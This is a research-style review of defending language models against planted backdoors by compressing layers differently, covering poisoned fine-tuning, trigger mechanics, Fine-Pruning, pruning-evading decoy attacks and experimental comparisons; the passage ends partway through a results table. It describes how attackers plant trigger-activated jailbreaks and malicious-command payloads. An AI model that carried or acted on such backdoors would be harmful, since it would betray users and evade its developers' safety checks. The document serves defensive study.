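# Layer-wise model compression as a defence against backdoor triggers in language models

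## Backdoor triggers and four ways to compress a layer

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, phrase, writing style or topic. The model behaves normally on every other input, so ordinary testing rarely finds the backdoor. Model compression simplifies a trained model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Engineers use it mainly to save memory and time, but security researchers also use it against backdoors. If a backdoor depends on weights that the model barely needs for anything else, simplifying the weights may disable the backdoor while the rest of the model keeps working.

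Most language models today are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers, often several dozen. A defender can compress every layer with the same method at the same strength (a uniform setting) or vary the method or strength from layer to layer (a layer-wise setting). There is some reason to expect layers to respond differently. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) simplified single weight matrices in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. This tended to hurt the model when done in early layers but could help in late ones. One change in one layer raised accuracy on a test of factual recall from 13.3% to 24.1%. Their model had no backdoor, so the result doesn't show whether the choice of layer matters for removing backdoors, or whether a defender who does not know the trigger can find the right layers.

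### How poisoned fine-tuning plants a backdoor

In an example from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests declines to tell a user how to hack a website, but explains how when the user adds the word "BadMagic" to the same question. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) compares such a trigger word to "sudo", the command that gives a Unix user administrator's powers. The trigger word works with any request, so the attacker doesn't need to find a new prompt each time.

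Attackers most often plant a backdoor through fine-tuning, a short round of further training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose. They can slip poisoned examples into someone else's fine-tuning data, or fine-tune a model themselves and publish it on a platform such as Hugging Face. Li, Huang and colleagues point out in *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, that other people may then adopt the published model without knowing about the backdoor.

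Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on a mixture of harmless instructions with helpful answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions that ended in the trigger (three Latin-looking words) with harmful answers. The refusals and the poisoned answers came in equal numbers, so the trigger was the only reliable sign of which harmful questions to answer. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. One model that saw 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused all of them when it was absent. It also refused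 93% of the time with a similar but wrong trigger, so the trigger it had learned was fairly specific.

In the notation of Li and colleagues, this kind of training minimises

loss on clean examples + λ · loss on backdoor examples,

where λ sets how much the planted behaviour counts. The trigger almost never occurs in natural text. The cheapest way to reduce the second term, according to *On the Privacy of LLMs*, is therefore a shortcut that leads from the trigger straight to the planted response and does not depend on the rest of the input. Meanwhile the clean term holds ordinary behaviour in place.

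That is mildly good news for a defender, since a shortcut may be a small and separable part of the model. There is also evidence that it leaves a mark in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic computed from the weights without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models (SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium), the statistic's top candidate out of the whole vocabulary was a token of the trigger phrase. Compression has to erase the mark, though, which is a different task from finding it.

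*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of trigger: a meaningless token such as "cf" at the start of a film review, an extra sentence about having watched a 3D film last weekend, an unusual sentence structure, an exam question rewritten in mock-Shakespearean English, and a whole topic. Because a style doesn't depend on any single token, the weights that detect it are probably harder to isolate than those that detect a rare token. The planted behaviour can be a jailbreak, as with "BadMagic", or the reverse, a targeted refusal, in which the model turns down a harmless request.

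### Four measurements

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. It means little without a baseline. In a jailbreak test by Li and colleagues, a Mistral-7B-Instruct model with no backdoor complied with about 84% of harmful requests. After a simple one-word poisoning attack, it complied with 90% when the trigger was present. The same attack on Llama-2-13B-Chat gave 9% without the trigger and 91% with it. An ASR of 84% after a defence would therefore return the Mistral model to its baseline, but would be a near-total failure for the Llama model.

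Benign utility is performance on ordinary tasks without the trigger, such as accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. The harmful-request refusal rate is the share of trigger-free harmful requests that the model refuses. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, often measured with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous.

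All four metrics are necessary because a broken model can have a low ASR. A model that produces gibberish after compression never completes a jailbreak, and neither does a model that refuses everything. Benign utility detects the gibberish, and the false refusal rate detects the blanket refusals. The harmful-request refusal rate shows whether compression has weakened refusals in general, in which case the model may still answer harmful requests that contain the trigger, but for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

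"Clean accuracy" means different things in different papers, which can mislead readers who compare them. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, and in the website example of *On the Privacy of LLMs*, it is the harmful-request refusal rate, measured on requests that lack the trigger. In work on image classifiers, it is the share of ordinary images that the network labels correctly.

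Fine-tuning also does damage. Souly and colleagues gave the original Llama model, a version fine-tuned on clean data, and the poisoned version 100 questions from each of several tests. On ARC-Easy, a school science test, the original scored 95%, the clean fine-tuned version 50% and the poisoned version 75%. False refusals on XSTest rose from 6% in the original to 29% in the clean version and 39% in the poisoned one. Accuracy fell partly because models fine-tuned on free-form answers struggled to reply with a single letter. Small gaps mean little with only 100 questions per test, but these are large. The fair comparison for a compressed model is the poisoned model before compression, because comparing it only with the original would make harm from fine-tuning look like harm from compression.

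### What a layer contains

A transformer turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes that list through its layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this list as a residual stream. Each component reads from the stream and adds its result back in.

A layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens and moves it to the current one. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) handles one token position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by an output matrix to return to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. A neuron's incoming weights determine the pattern it reacts to, and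 its outgoing weights determine what it then adds to the stream.

In the standard design that Sharma and colleagues describe, each layer has six main weight matrices: query, key, value and output matrices for attention, and input and output matrices for the MLP. A 32-layer model therefore has 192, and a layer-wise setting can in principle treat each one differently. With so many possible combinations, a search guided by a few test scores can easily find one that scores well by chance.

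Heads and neurons all write into the same residual stream, so every later layer can read what an earlier layer adds. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) uses this property to trace how components build on one another. A backdoor could therefore work in stages, with an early head detecting the trigger and later neurons producing the response. Breaking one indispensable stage would disable it. But if several layers carried the same signal in parallel, a defender would have to compress all of them.

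### The four operators

Let W be one weight matrix, with entries Wᵢⱼ that connect input j to output i, and let W′ be its compressed replacement.

Pruning sets weights to zero, and the fraction it removes is the sparsity. Magnitude pruning removes the small ones:

W′ᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ if |Wᵢⱼ| ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise,

where the threshold τ determines the sparsity. Pruning can also take out larger units, such as a whole neuron, head or layer.

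Size alone is a poor guide to importance in large language models, because some inputs are about a hundred times larger than the rest. A small weight on a huge input can matter more than a large weight on a faint one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore proposed a method called Wanda, which scores each weight by

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖.

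Here Xⱼ is the vector of values that input j takes over a sample of calibration text, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is its Euclidean length. Wanda deletes the same percentage of weights from each row of W, choosing those with the lowest scores. With half its weights deleted, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 54.2% on seven tasks under Wanda and 46.9% under magnitude pruning, compared with 60.0% for the full model. Sun and colleagues used a uniform setting, with the same sparsity in every matrix they pruned.

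The choice of calibration text matters for backdoors. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages of ordinary web text. If none contains the trigger, an input that is active only on triggered text has a norm near zero, so every weight attached to it scores low, however large the weight is.

Rank reduction works on directions instead of entries. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

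W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

Each piece takes one input direction v, turns it into one output direction u, and scales it by a strength σ, the singular value. Truncated SVD keeps the first r pieces and drops the rest:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

No matrix of rank r or less is closer to W than its rank-r truncated SVD, by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem. This measure of closeness weights all input directions equally, so truncated SVD, like magnitude pruning, does not account for which directions real text uses.

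Shrinkage multiplies weights by a factor between 0 and 1:

W′ = αW, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The factor can apply to the whole matrix, to one component of it (such as the change that fine-tuning made), or to each weight separately. *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (Chai and Chen, 2022) uses a separate factor for each weight to defend image classifiers against backdoors. The method first searches for a small change to the images that misleads the network as badly as possible, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger. It then lowers the factors of the weights that respond to this change, while a second term in the objective protects accuracy on clean images. Pruning is the special case in which every factor is 0 or 1. Chai and Chen preferred values in between because they preserve more of what the network needs for clean inputs.

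Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision by rounding it to a grid of step s:

W′ᵢⱼ = s · round(Wᵢⱼ / s).

*Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (Rakka, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a common symmetric scheme in which the step for b bits is the largest absolute weight divided by 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1. This gives 127 steps on either side of zero at 8 bits but only 7 at 4 bits. Mixed precision, the layer-wise version, uses smaller steps for sensitive layers. Plain rounding handles each weight independently. Adaptive schemes, such as those in *Revisiting Adaptive Rounding with Vectorized Reparameterization for LLM Quantization* (2026), learn whether to round each weight up or down, so a weight's rounded value depends on the scheme as well as the step size.

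### One small matrix through all four

Let W = diag(4, 1, 0.4), the 3-by-3 matrix with these numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The entries 4 and 1 carry useful abilities, and the entry 0.4 carries the trigger. The input to the 0.4 entry is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the planted behaviour occurs when that entry's output exceeds 0.3. Without compression, the trigger produces an output of 0.4, so the backdoor works.

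| Operation | Result | Backdoor | Useful entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | diag(4, 1, 0.4) | fires | 4 and 1 |
| Prune entries below 0.5 | diag(4, 1, 0) | silent | unchanged |
| Keep rank 2 | diag(4, 1, 0) | silent | unchanged |
| Multiply by 0.5 | diag(2, 0.5, 0.2) | silent | halved |
| Round to step 1 | diag(4, 1, 0) | silent | unchanged |
| Round to step 0.5 | diag(4, 1, 0.5) | fires more strongly | unchanged |

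Shrinking the whole matrix disables the backdoor but also shrinks the useful entries. The mildest factor that works is 0.75, which reduces those entries by a quarter. The method works only because the backdoor has a firing threshold and its signal is only slightly above it.

Coarser rounding does not steadily weaken the backdoor, so testing at one precision gives little information about another. With the symmetric scheme, 8 bits give a step of about 0.03 and leave the trigger entry at 0.41. At 4 bits the step is 4/7, and the entry rises to 0.57. At 3 bits the step is 4/3, and the entry rounds to 0. At 2 bits the useful entry, 1, also rounds to 0. An attacker can exploit this unevenness. For example, a trigger entry of 0.27 does not set off the backdoor at full precision, but it does after being rounded to 0.5 on a grid of step 0.5. This is a toy version of a compression-activated backdoor,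 which works only after compression.

Now let the trigger entry be 6, so that W = diag(4, 1, 6). Keeping rank 2 retains the 6 and the 4 and discards the useful 1. Any magnitude threshold high enough to delete the 6 also deletes the 4 and the 1. Shrinkage would need a factor of 0.05 to suppress the trigger, which would leave the useful entries at 0.2 and 0.05. No sensible quantization grid rounds 6 to zero. All four methods rely on the planted part of a matrix being weak, but researchers have found triggers in strong singular directions.

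A score that includes activation does better. If the trigger's input is never active on the calibration text, the 6 scores close to zero and is the first nonzero entry removed, provided that the rule ranks scores across the whole matrix. Wanda ranks scores within each row, so it would keep the 6, but only because each row of this toy matrix has a single nonzero entry. In a real matrix, the trigger weight would be ranked against thousands of others in its row.

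The diagonal form is also too favourable to pruning because it gives the trigger its own entry. Suppose we rotate the matrix with values 4, 1 and 0.4 so that the useful ability of strength 1 and the trigger both lie at 45 degrees to the second and third coordinates. The rows of W become (4, 0, 0), (0, 0.7, 0.3) and (0, 0.3, 0.7). The singular values are still 4, 1 and 0.4, and the matrix performs the same computation in rotated coordinates. But the trigger no longer has its own entry, and its strength of 0.4 is now the difference between 0.7 and 0.3.

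Keeping rank 2 still removes the trigger exactly and leaves the useful directions unchanged. Pruning entries below 0.5 now deletes the two 0.3s, which raises the trigger's strength from 0.4 to 0.7 and cuts the useful ability from 1 to 0.7. No magnitude threshold removes the trigger and keeps the ability. The rounding results are the reverse of the earlier ones. Step 1 raises the trigger's strength to 1, while step 0.5 turns all four entries into 0.5, which cancels the trigger.

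Whether a backdoor trigger lines up with single coordinates depends on the component of the transformer. Ferrando and colleagues explain that when two matrices are multiplied directly, inserting a rotation after one and undoing it before the other does not change the output. The value and output matrices of an attention head form such a pair, so there is no reason to expect a trigger to line up with single coordinates between them. In the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the output, and individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful on their own. Pruning neurons is therefore more likely to remove a backdoor cleanly than pruning scattered entries of an attention matrix.

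### Fine-Pruning and the dormant-neuron hypothesis

Compression was first used against backdoors in image and speech recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained networks that performed well on clean images and misbehaved on triggered ones, including a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed limits when they had a special sticker. They also observed that triggered images activated neurons that clean images left dormant. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) built a defence on that observation in *Fine-Pruning*. They reasoned that a network that can learn a planted behaviour without losing its normal one must have spare capacity, and that the backdoor is probably stored there.

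Their pruning defence needs clean data but no knowledge of the trigger. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy falls too far. In their tests, pruning went through three phases. The first removals changed nothing, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activated those neurons. The next removed neurons that only triggered inputs activated, so the attack mostly stopped working while accuracy held. Further pruning reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

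Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, arguing that later layers encode features more sparsely, so pruning there has more effect. They did not test this argument by pruning all layers equally. They tried the method on three backdoors: sunglasses that made a face-recognition network report a chosen person, a noise pattern in spoken digits, and a Post-it note on traffic signs. They stopped pruning when accuracy had fallen by 4%, at which point the attack success rate (ASR) had dropped from 99% to 0%, from 77% to 13% and from 98% to 35%, respectively. The ASR fell sharply only after they had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons.

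The same paper also describes an attack that defeats pruning. An attacker who expects pruning can prune the clean network first, train the backdoor into the neurons that remain, and put the pruned neurons back as decoys that stay dormant on clean inputs. The defender then prunes the decoys and leaves the backdoor in place. On the face network, the backdoor failed only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. On the speech network, pruning until the attack success rate fell to 13% reduced accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% without the decoys.

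Compression without retraining was not enough against an informed attacker, even in the setting where the idea originated, so *Fine-Pruning* prunes the network and then fine-tunes it on clean data. Fine-tuning alone hardly changes dormant neurons, because clean data produce almost no gradient there, but pruning removes them. If the attacker moves the backdoor into neurons that are active on clean data, fine-tuning overwrites it. The ASR on speech fell to 2% for the ordinary attack and 0% for the pruning-aware one. On traffic signs it was still 29% and 37%, although there any misclassification counted as a success for the attacker.

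All of these networks were convolutional classifiers with ReLU activations, which output exactly zero for any negative input. Liu and colleagues said they could not be sure the defence carried over to other architectures. Many language models use smoother activation functions, so whether a neuron is dormant becomes a matter of degree. A model that writes open-ended text also has far more normal behaviour to preserve than a classifier of ten spoken digits.

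For language models, the dormant-neuron idea is therefore a hypothesis with two parts, either of which could be false on its own. The first is that planted behaviour sits mostly in components that are inactive on clean text. The second is that a compression rule based only on weights and clean activations will remove those components before it damages anything useful. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes an attack for which the first part holds, because it writes the backdoor directly into neurons with little effect on benign tasks. The paper notes that this low impact makes the neurons candidates for pruning but does not establish that any particular pruning rule removes the payload.

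## Choosing layers and testing the choice against a uniform setting

The dormant-neuron hypothesis concerns which components hold a backdoor. A defender who compresses some layers harder than others also assumes that depth matters. If the backdoor depends on only a few layers, strong compression there may remove it while the rest of the model stays intact. If some layers tolerate compression better than others, the defender can compress those harder with little loss of ordinary ability. This approach fails when the trigger and ordinary ability depend on the same layers.

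### Where the Gaperon triggers act

The most detailed evidence on depth comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A certain three-word Latin phrase after an English passage makes the model continue in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German. Software can identify the output language, so ASR is easy to measure. The same group at the French research institute Inria ran the next three studies, so they share a model family and probably some limitations.

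Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They ran the model on a passage with the real trigger and again with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. Then they copied one component's output from the real run into the fake one and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. The trigger information formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model, but the attention heads with the strongest effect on the output were much later. In the 8B model, the three heads that stood out for French were in layers 27 and 30 of 32.

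Lasnier and colleagues repeated the test on passages that were already in French or German, with no trigger. Of the ten most important heads for a trigger, three to six were also among the ten most important for ordinary foreign-language text. Chance would produce almost no overlap. The trigger mostly reuses heads that the model needs for writing French or German, so the dormant-neuron hypothesis fails here, at least for heads. They warn that deleting such heads could damage the model's general ability.

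*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the text, and no head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, whose MLPs add nothing to it. The MLP in the last layer, 31, turns it into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect. Corrupting the last position at any layer disabled the trigger but also impaired the model.

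Each part of this path is awkward to compress. The early part is spread across many heads, so a defender would have to compress a lot of them. The signal mostly bypasses the middle layers through the residual stream, so compressing their weights would probably leave it intact. The last MLP is an obvious target, but it processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way.

### Removing the trigger's features layer by layer

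Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for something smaller than a whole head or layer to remove. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, and searched for features that were active on the last token of a trigger but inactive on translation requests and general text. They then set the ten best-scoring features to zero and counted how many of 100 triggered prompts still made the model switch language. Because an autoencoder copies activations imperfectly and can break a backdoor by accident, they accepted a result only if the model still switched at least half the time with the autoencoder in place and no features zeroed.

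At layer 15 of the 8B model, zeroing features in the residual stream cut the rate of switching to French from 82% to 3% and to German from 92% to 0%. At layer 26 it lowered the German rate by 73 percentage points but the French rate by only 6. At layer 31 the French rate rose from 71% to 77% after the intervention. Antoun and colleagues suggest that by the last layer the trigger's signal has already become an ordinary decision to write French. The figures for layers 15 and 26 come from the best of several training runs, so they somewhat overstate the typical effect.

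The effective layers were different in the 1B model. Zeroing features there reduced the French trigger's success by at least 80 points at each of layers 2 to 8, while the largest reduction for the German trigger was 68 points, at layer 11. The best layers for removal therefore differed between two similar triggers that the same developers had planted in the same model. The two triggers also shared no strong features in the 1B model, whereas in the 8B model they shared some in 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible.

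The researchers could also induce French more easily than German. Adding one French feature to prompts without a trigger made the 8B model switch to French 89% of the time, but the same treatment almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the training data, less than 1% of which was German. Suppressing a trigger is apparently easier than imitating it when the model is poor at the target behaviour.

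These results don't establish which layers a defender should compress. Erasing a feature from the residual stream after layer 15 shows that the signal passes that point, but the weights that produced it may be ten layers earlier. The outputs of layer 15's own attention and MLP blocks are a better guide to what compressing that layer would do. Some features in those outputs detected the trigger perfectly, but zeroing them never lowered the switching rate by more than 4 points.

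The map also depends on the data used to train the autoencoder. At layer 8 of the 1B model, an autoencoder trained on the normal data mixture lowered the French rate by only 5 points, while one trained on data with many more trigger examples lowered it by at least 80.

### Do other backdoors use the same components?

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put eight backdoors into each of six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families and removed them one at a time. Two backdoors switched the language, two made the text positive or negative, two forced upper or lower case, and two made the model write a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on text that contained the trigger but continued normally.

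In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training for the same time on text without triggers had no such effect, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result. Fixed-sentence backdoors kept an ASR near 100% when other kinds of backdoor were removed, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others.

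Bouger and colleagues then measured how far each removal had shifted the output of every attention head and MLP on triggered text. Removing one backdoor also suppressed another when the two removals produced similar patterns of shifts. Across the backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, the distance between the patterns had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the ASR that remained. This suggests that some backdoors depend on similar components and others do not. A choice of layers that works against a language switch could therefore fail against a fixed sentence in the same model. The evidence is indirect, because Bouger and colleagues retrained the models instead of compressing them. All eight triggers also had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of three odd words.

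When a backdoor is planted by fine-tuning, some layers also seem to absorb more of it than others. In a test reported in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), half of the fine-tuning examples contained a trigger and a harmful answer, and freezing the layers whose internal representations shift most during fine-tuning substantially reduced the attack's success. A defender who downloads a finished model can't use this defence, because the fine-tuning has already happened.

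### Layers also differ in what ordinary ability tolerates

Sharma and colleagues found that early layers suffered more from simplification than late ones. Engineers now use such differences when compressing models for purposes other than backdoor defence. In *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026) choose a separate rank for each weight matrix. They cut one matrix at a time to a low rank and measure how much the model's predictions change. From that measurement and the matrix's singular values, they estimate the damage at every other rank. A solver then picks the ranks that minimise total estimated damage for a given model size. On a model with 70 billion parameters, this scored 4.0 percentage points higher than treating every matrix the same way.

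Their estimate corrects for depth, because errors from early layers grow as they pass through later ones, so adding up the damage from each layer gives too low a total. In image models, *APQF* (Jafari, Bilwal and colleagues, 2026) set pruning ratios and bit-widths layer by layer, and uniform compression lost the most accuracy for the same amount of computation.

Neither group studied backdoors, but their results matter for backdoor defence. A layer-wise setting could beat a uniform one without locating the backdoor, because it lets the defender compress more for the same loss of ability. That would still be a useful defence, but its success would not show that the chosen layers had anything to do with the trigger.

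### The choice as an optimisation problem

Let c = (c₁, …, c_L) be the settings for a model's L layers, where each c names an operator and a strength, or leaves the layer alone. The defender wants to

minimise ASR(c)

subject to

U₀ − U(c) ≤ ε_U,
H₀ − H(c) ≤ ε_H,
F(c) − F₀ ≤ ε_F.

Here U is benign utility, H is the harmful-request refusal rate and F is the false refusal rate. The subscript 0 marks the backdoored model before compression, and each ε is the largest loss the defender will accept. A uniform setting is the special case where every c is equal.

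The two refusal constraints matter because a backdoor can overlap with the model's mechanism for refusal. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes backdoors that work through a single direction in a model's activations. That direction correlates with the directions behind refusal, so deleting it outright makes the model less safe.

Even a coarse grid gives too many combinations to test them all. Four operators at three strengths each, plus the option of no compression, give 13 options per layer, so a 32-layer model has 13³², or about 4 × 10³⁵, combinations. Testing a billion of them every second would take roughly a billion times the age of the universe. Choosing a setting for each weight matrix separately would raise the exponent from 32 to 192.

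Testing 32 layers one at a time, at 12 settings each, takes 384 runs, or under seven hours at a minute per run. Testing every pair of layers takes 71,424 runs, or about 50 days. The one-layer search is faster, but it assumes that the effects of compressing separate layers add up. If two layers carry the trigger's signal in parallel, compressing either one alone changes nothing, so this search would miss both. Thoma and colleagues found that damage to the model's ability doesn't simply add up across layers either.

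Even with 384 runs, the best result can be due to chance. Suppose that no setting has any effect and the true ASR is 50%. If every run uses 100 fresh prompts, the lowest ASR among the 384 will be about 35%. A defender who reports that run will seem to have found a promising layer.

Rules with few adjustable numbers avoid much of this problem. For example, a defender can prune more attention heads in deeper layers, which leaves one or two numbers to tune. ProtoPurify, the method in *Plato's Form* (2026), narrows the choice by finding a boundary layer where editing should begin. Such rules work only if the backdoor is roughly in the layers they change most.

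### Searching without the trigger

The optimisation is large, but a worse problem is that nobody can measure ASR without the trigger, and a defender who knows the trigger could often just block it or train the model to ignore it. In practice, a defender has to minimise some other measure and hope that ASR falls with it.

The simplest stand-in is importance on clean data. The defender removes the parts of the model that matter least on ordinary text, as Liu and colleagues did in image networks. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) similarly removes the least informative attention heads while monitoring accuracy on clean validation data. This requires no guess about the trigger and no second model. But it relies on the dormant-neuron hypothesis, and the overlap that Lasnier and colleagues found is a clear counterexample to it.

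Another approach is to plant a known backdoor, find a setting that removes it, and hope that the same setting removes the unknown one. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses this idea, and Bouger and colleagues propose it based on their results. The defender can measure the ASR of the planted trigger exactly. However, the unknown backdoor may survive, as the fixed-sentence backdoors did when every other kind was removed. A defender would do better to plant several kinds and accept only settings that suppress all of them.

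A clean reference model gives more direct information. If the defender has the base model from before the suspicious fine-tuning, subtracting its weights isolates everything the fine-tuning changed, including the backdoor. The difference also includes any useful skills the fine-tuning added, so its size in a layer doesn't measure how much of the backdoor that layer holds. The base model must also be clean, so the method doesn't work against backdoors planted in pretraining, such as those in Gaperon.

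Some defenders use harmless phrases in place of the trigger. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested this on LoRA adapters of rank at most 8, which store the fine-tuning update to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, A and B. They compared the adapter's output with and without an ending such as "thank you", found the direction in which the output changed most, and deleted that direction from B. This lowered ASR from 94% to 0% on an adapter with three real triggers.

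The polite phrases worked because the adapter was narrow. Almost any change to the input of such an adapter changes its output mainly along its strongest direction, and in these adapters the backdoor used that direction too. The method therefore deletes the strongest direction whether or not it is malicious. On a clean adapter trained to write short replies, it raised the average length from 56 to 119 characters, most of the way back to the base model's 141. When the trigger was a double-negative sentence structure, the attack success rate was still 54% after the method was applied.

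Harmless prompts did worse on a more varied set of models. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing their activations along a chosen direction. A direction derived from six generic questions worked no better than random directions. One derived from the trigger did better, but a real user wouldn't have the trigger. The study changed activations, not weights, so the result doesn't carry over directly to compression. But it shows that researchers need to test a stand-in on models whose triggers they know, to check whether settings that score well on it also have a low ASR.

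### What a fair comparison requires

Every uniform setting is also a possible layer-wise setting, so the best layer-wise setting can never be worse than the best uniform one on the data used for the search. Researchers who compare the two carelessly could find an advantage that exists only because the layer-wise search had more options.

The numbers below are invented for an imaginary backdoored model. They show how the choice of what to hold equal in the comparison can decide the result.

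| Setting (invented numbers) | Weights removed | MMLU accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Uniform pruning | 20% | 58% | 40% |
| Layer-wise pruning | 20% | 55% | 15% |
| Uniform pruning, stronger | 30% | 55% | 15% |

With 20% of the weights removed in both cases, layer-wise pruning gives an ASR of 15% and uniform pruning gives 40%, but layer-wise pruning also lowers accuracy by 5 points instead of 2. Uniform pruning reaches the same 15% ASR when it also loses 5 points of accuracy. The layer-wise setting therefore has a lower ASR only because it does more damage per weight, perhaps by pruning layers that the rest of the model depends on.

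Someone who must shrink a model to fit a particular device has good reason to compare settings at equal size. A defender who cares only about the backdoor should compare them at equal loss of utility, with both refusal rates held within the same limits. Sparsity is a poor common scale because its meaning depends on what it is a fraction of. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, pruning 50% of an adapter's weights removes about 0.15% of the weights in the whole model. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) matches on utility by giving its Fine-Pruning baseline the highest pruning ratio, between 10% and 95%, that lowers performance on clean inputs by no more than 2.5%.

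Comparing methods at one matched point is still not enough. Fu and Gao tested several ways of removing some of the eight channels in an adapter, starting from an average ASR of 60% over 20 different input endings. Removing the single least active channel left an ASR of 49%, while deleting one well-chosen direction brought it to 0%. But removing the four least active channels also brought it to 0%, and another pruning rule did so with two channels while changing the weights less than deleting the direction did. A test that removed only one of the least active channels would have made the direction method look clearly better. Plotting the lowest ASR against the loss of utility over a range of strengths shows where, if anywhere, each method is better.

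The same experiment shows why a random control matters. Removing two channels at random cut the ASR to 5.4%, so most of the apparent success of choosing channels carefully would have come from removing any two. For a layer-wise setting, the matching control applies the same mix of operators and strengths to randomly chosen layers. *ToxScreen* (2026) includes random pruning alongside its layer-wise and global methods. A second control could use a layer-wise setting tuned only to preserve utility, which would show whether any gain comes from finding the backdoor or just from sparing fragile layers.

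The final test must use triggers, and ideally models, that were not used in the search. Otherwise the search may find the layers that matter for one trigger in one model, as in the 1B Gaperon model, where the results for French and German differed. The uniform baseline should be tuned as thoroughly as the layer-wise setting. Testing uniform compression at only three strengths per operator would be unfair when the layer-wise search has 384 runs, and a finer grid takes little extra compute.

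Repeating the whole procedure, including planting the backdoor, with several random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. The utility tests should also include written answers, because Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's prose.

### The closest direct test

No published study seems to have assigned pruning, rank reduction, shrinkage and quantisation to different layers of a backdoored model and compared the result with uniform settings. In work on ordinary compression, *SPQ* (2026) combines several methods in one model, and Jafari and colleagues set both pruning and precision by layer, but neither study involves a backdoored model. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* edits a backdoored model layer by layer, but it uses a single kind of edit and information about the trigger.

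Fu and Gao come closest, with a test that varies the layers but not the operator. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer model, on 1,000 harmless instructions and 50 poisoned ones. The trigger was a short code comment, and the planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. They measured ASR on 240 inputs, made from 12 new instructions with 20 different endings each. The backdoored model produced the command on 60.4% of them.

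They then deleted the trigger's main direction from only some layers. They scaled each edit so that the total change to the adapter's weights was the same in every case, and small enough that no choice of layers removed the backdoor completely.

| Layers edited, equal change to the weights | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| Early (0–7) | 70.8% |
| Middle (8–15) | 66.7% |
| Late (16–23) | 12.5% |
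| All 24 layers | 19.6% |

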